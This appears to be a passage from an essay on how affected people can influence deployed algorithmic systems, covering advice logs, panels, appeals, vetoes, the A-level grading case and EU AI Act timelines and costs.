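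Suppose a developer asks dialysis nurses about the alert model, and they say it rarely flags their patients. The record might list three possible updates: more dialysis patients in the training data, a lower threshold for them, or a note telling wards to keep checking them by hand. If the developer chooses the note because it is cheap, the log shows that choice and the reason for it, and also that the model still catches the same share of deteriorating dialysis patients. Barker and colleagues call a change like the note an "ecosystem update" because it alters the model's surroundings.

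Every record starts with a request from the developer, so the format has no natural place for a complaint from someone the developer never thought to ask. Services Australia, for example, would not have appeared in a record. The developer also measures each update's effect with its own metrics, which may not cover the subject of the complaint. Both problems are easy to fix by letting outsiders open a record and say whether the update resolved their complaint.

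Barker and colleagues interviewed practitioners about whether the logs would be practical and collected three real examples from different industries. This is evidence that people can fill in the logs, but not that the logs improve systems. A developer could carefully record advice and still ignore it, although an auditor could then see that from the log.

### Consultation, panels, appeals and vetoes

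How much influence people have depends on what happens when the deployer disagrees with them. After a consultation, the deployer can go ahead even if people object. A standing panel can return to the same question after each update, which suits changing conditions better, but its members may not include the people affected by the problem. If a hospital draws 12 patients at random for a panel, there is a 78% chance that it will include nobody from a group that makes up 2% of patients. Groups this small need reserved seats or a separate way to raise concerns.

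An appeal lets a person challenge a decision about their own case. This works for a rejected loan, because the applicant knows about the rejection, but it rarely helps someone who should have received an alert and didn't, because they may not know they missed one. Appeals can also distort the data. If mostly confident, well-advised applicants appeal, the bank mostly corrects its mistakes about people like them, and a model retrained on the corrected records learns more about them than about other applicants.

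The AI Act lets anyone who suspects a breach complain to the national authority, and the Omnibus allows the AI Office to use its powers after such a complaint even before it opens an investigation. Public bodies that protect fundamental rights can also get a system's documents through the authority. This helps affected parties who could never obtain the documents themselves, but someone still has to suspect that something is wrong.

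In *Co-Producing AI*, Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025) go furthest by proposing a veto for the communities who live with a system. They want citizens to help frame the problem and design, deploy and maintain the system. Of these stages, framing matters most for disputes like the one over predicting cost instead of illness.

A veto is simplest before release, when blocking the system leaves everyone where they were. Once the model is running, vetoing an update keeps the old version in use, and that version may be getting worse. If five groups each independently block one update in five, about two-thirds of updates are blocked. A veto over updates therefore needs a rule for what happens after an update is blocked, such as returning to the nurses' regular rounds until the groups agree.

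### What participation has changed

In a few cases, people outside the development team demonstrably changed a system. Mushkani and colleagues cite WeBuildAI, a 2019 project in which donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and staff of a food-donation service helped design the algorithm that decides where donations go. Each participant built a model of their own priorities, and the algorithm used these models to cast votes on each delivery. The researchers reported a fairer distribution of food, and the process exposed inconsistencies in how the staff had been deciding. The service was small and its stakeholders largely shared its purpose, so the project provides little evidence about cases such as a bank and the applicants it rejects.

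Protest has changed larger systems more quickly. In August 2020, after school exams were cancelled because of the pandemic, England's exam regulator used a statistical model to set A-level grades. The model lowered about 39% of the grades teachers had proposed, and the government dropped it four days after students got their results. Tens of thousands of people had received bad news on the same morning, and many could compare their results with what their teachers expected. The patients harmed by the care-management algorithm could not make such a comparison and depended on researchers who had the records.

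We know about these cases because they succeeded, so we can't use them to estimate how often participation works. But they suggest that access to information matters at least as much as a formal role in the decision. For example, a patient panel that never sees error rates for dialysis patients is in a weaker position than an outsider who has the records.

Mushkani and colleagues report that developers usually consult people briefly or during a single phase, while experts keep control over how the problem is defined and what happens after release. Critics call consultation "participation washing" when it makes a project look legitimate without affecting it. The paper's own proposals come from a literature review and four workshops in Montreal with nine researchers, six industry practitioners and five civil-society advocates. A related weakness is that these twenty people are not a sample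 of those who live with the systems, though they may well be right about what communities need.

### Cost, competition and slow rules

Participants also give up time and money to take part. One member of those workshops said that monthly meetings were possible only if the budget covered childcare and travel. If 12 people meet every month and each needs £150 for time and expenses, the panel costs £21,600 a year. That would be a negligible expense for a large developer but might be a noticeable one for a small hospital. Fifty hospitals using the same model could share one panel.

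Delay often costs more than the meetings themselves. A developer that waits three months for a panel may lose customers to one that doesn't, so even a company that values the advice has a reason to seek less of it or seek it late. A rule that applies to every competitor removes most of this disadvantage, but it also adds paperwork, which burdens small firms most.

European lawmakers accepted part of this argument. The original Act required companies to ensure that their staff had a sufficient understanding of AI. After businesses objected, the European Union required companies only to take measures that support this understanding, without guaranteeing that any individual reaches a particular level. It also gave up its power to impose a binding template for monitoring plans, so that developers could fit the plan to their own organisation. That flexibility is sensible for systems as different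 as a credit score and a pacemaker, but regulators will find it harder to compare two companies' plans or notice omissions.

The EU says it postponed the deadlines because the technical standards and many of the national authorities were not ready, and enforcing the rules anyway would have raised costs without good reason. A company can hardly prove that it meets a standard that has not been written. But hospitals and banks did not delay using the models. The rules for products such as the alert model will start in August 2028, four years after the Act entered into force, and a design already on sale by then can remain exempt for longer.
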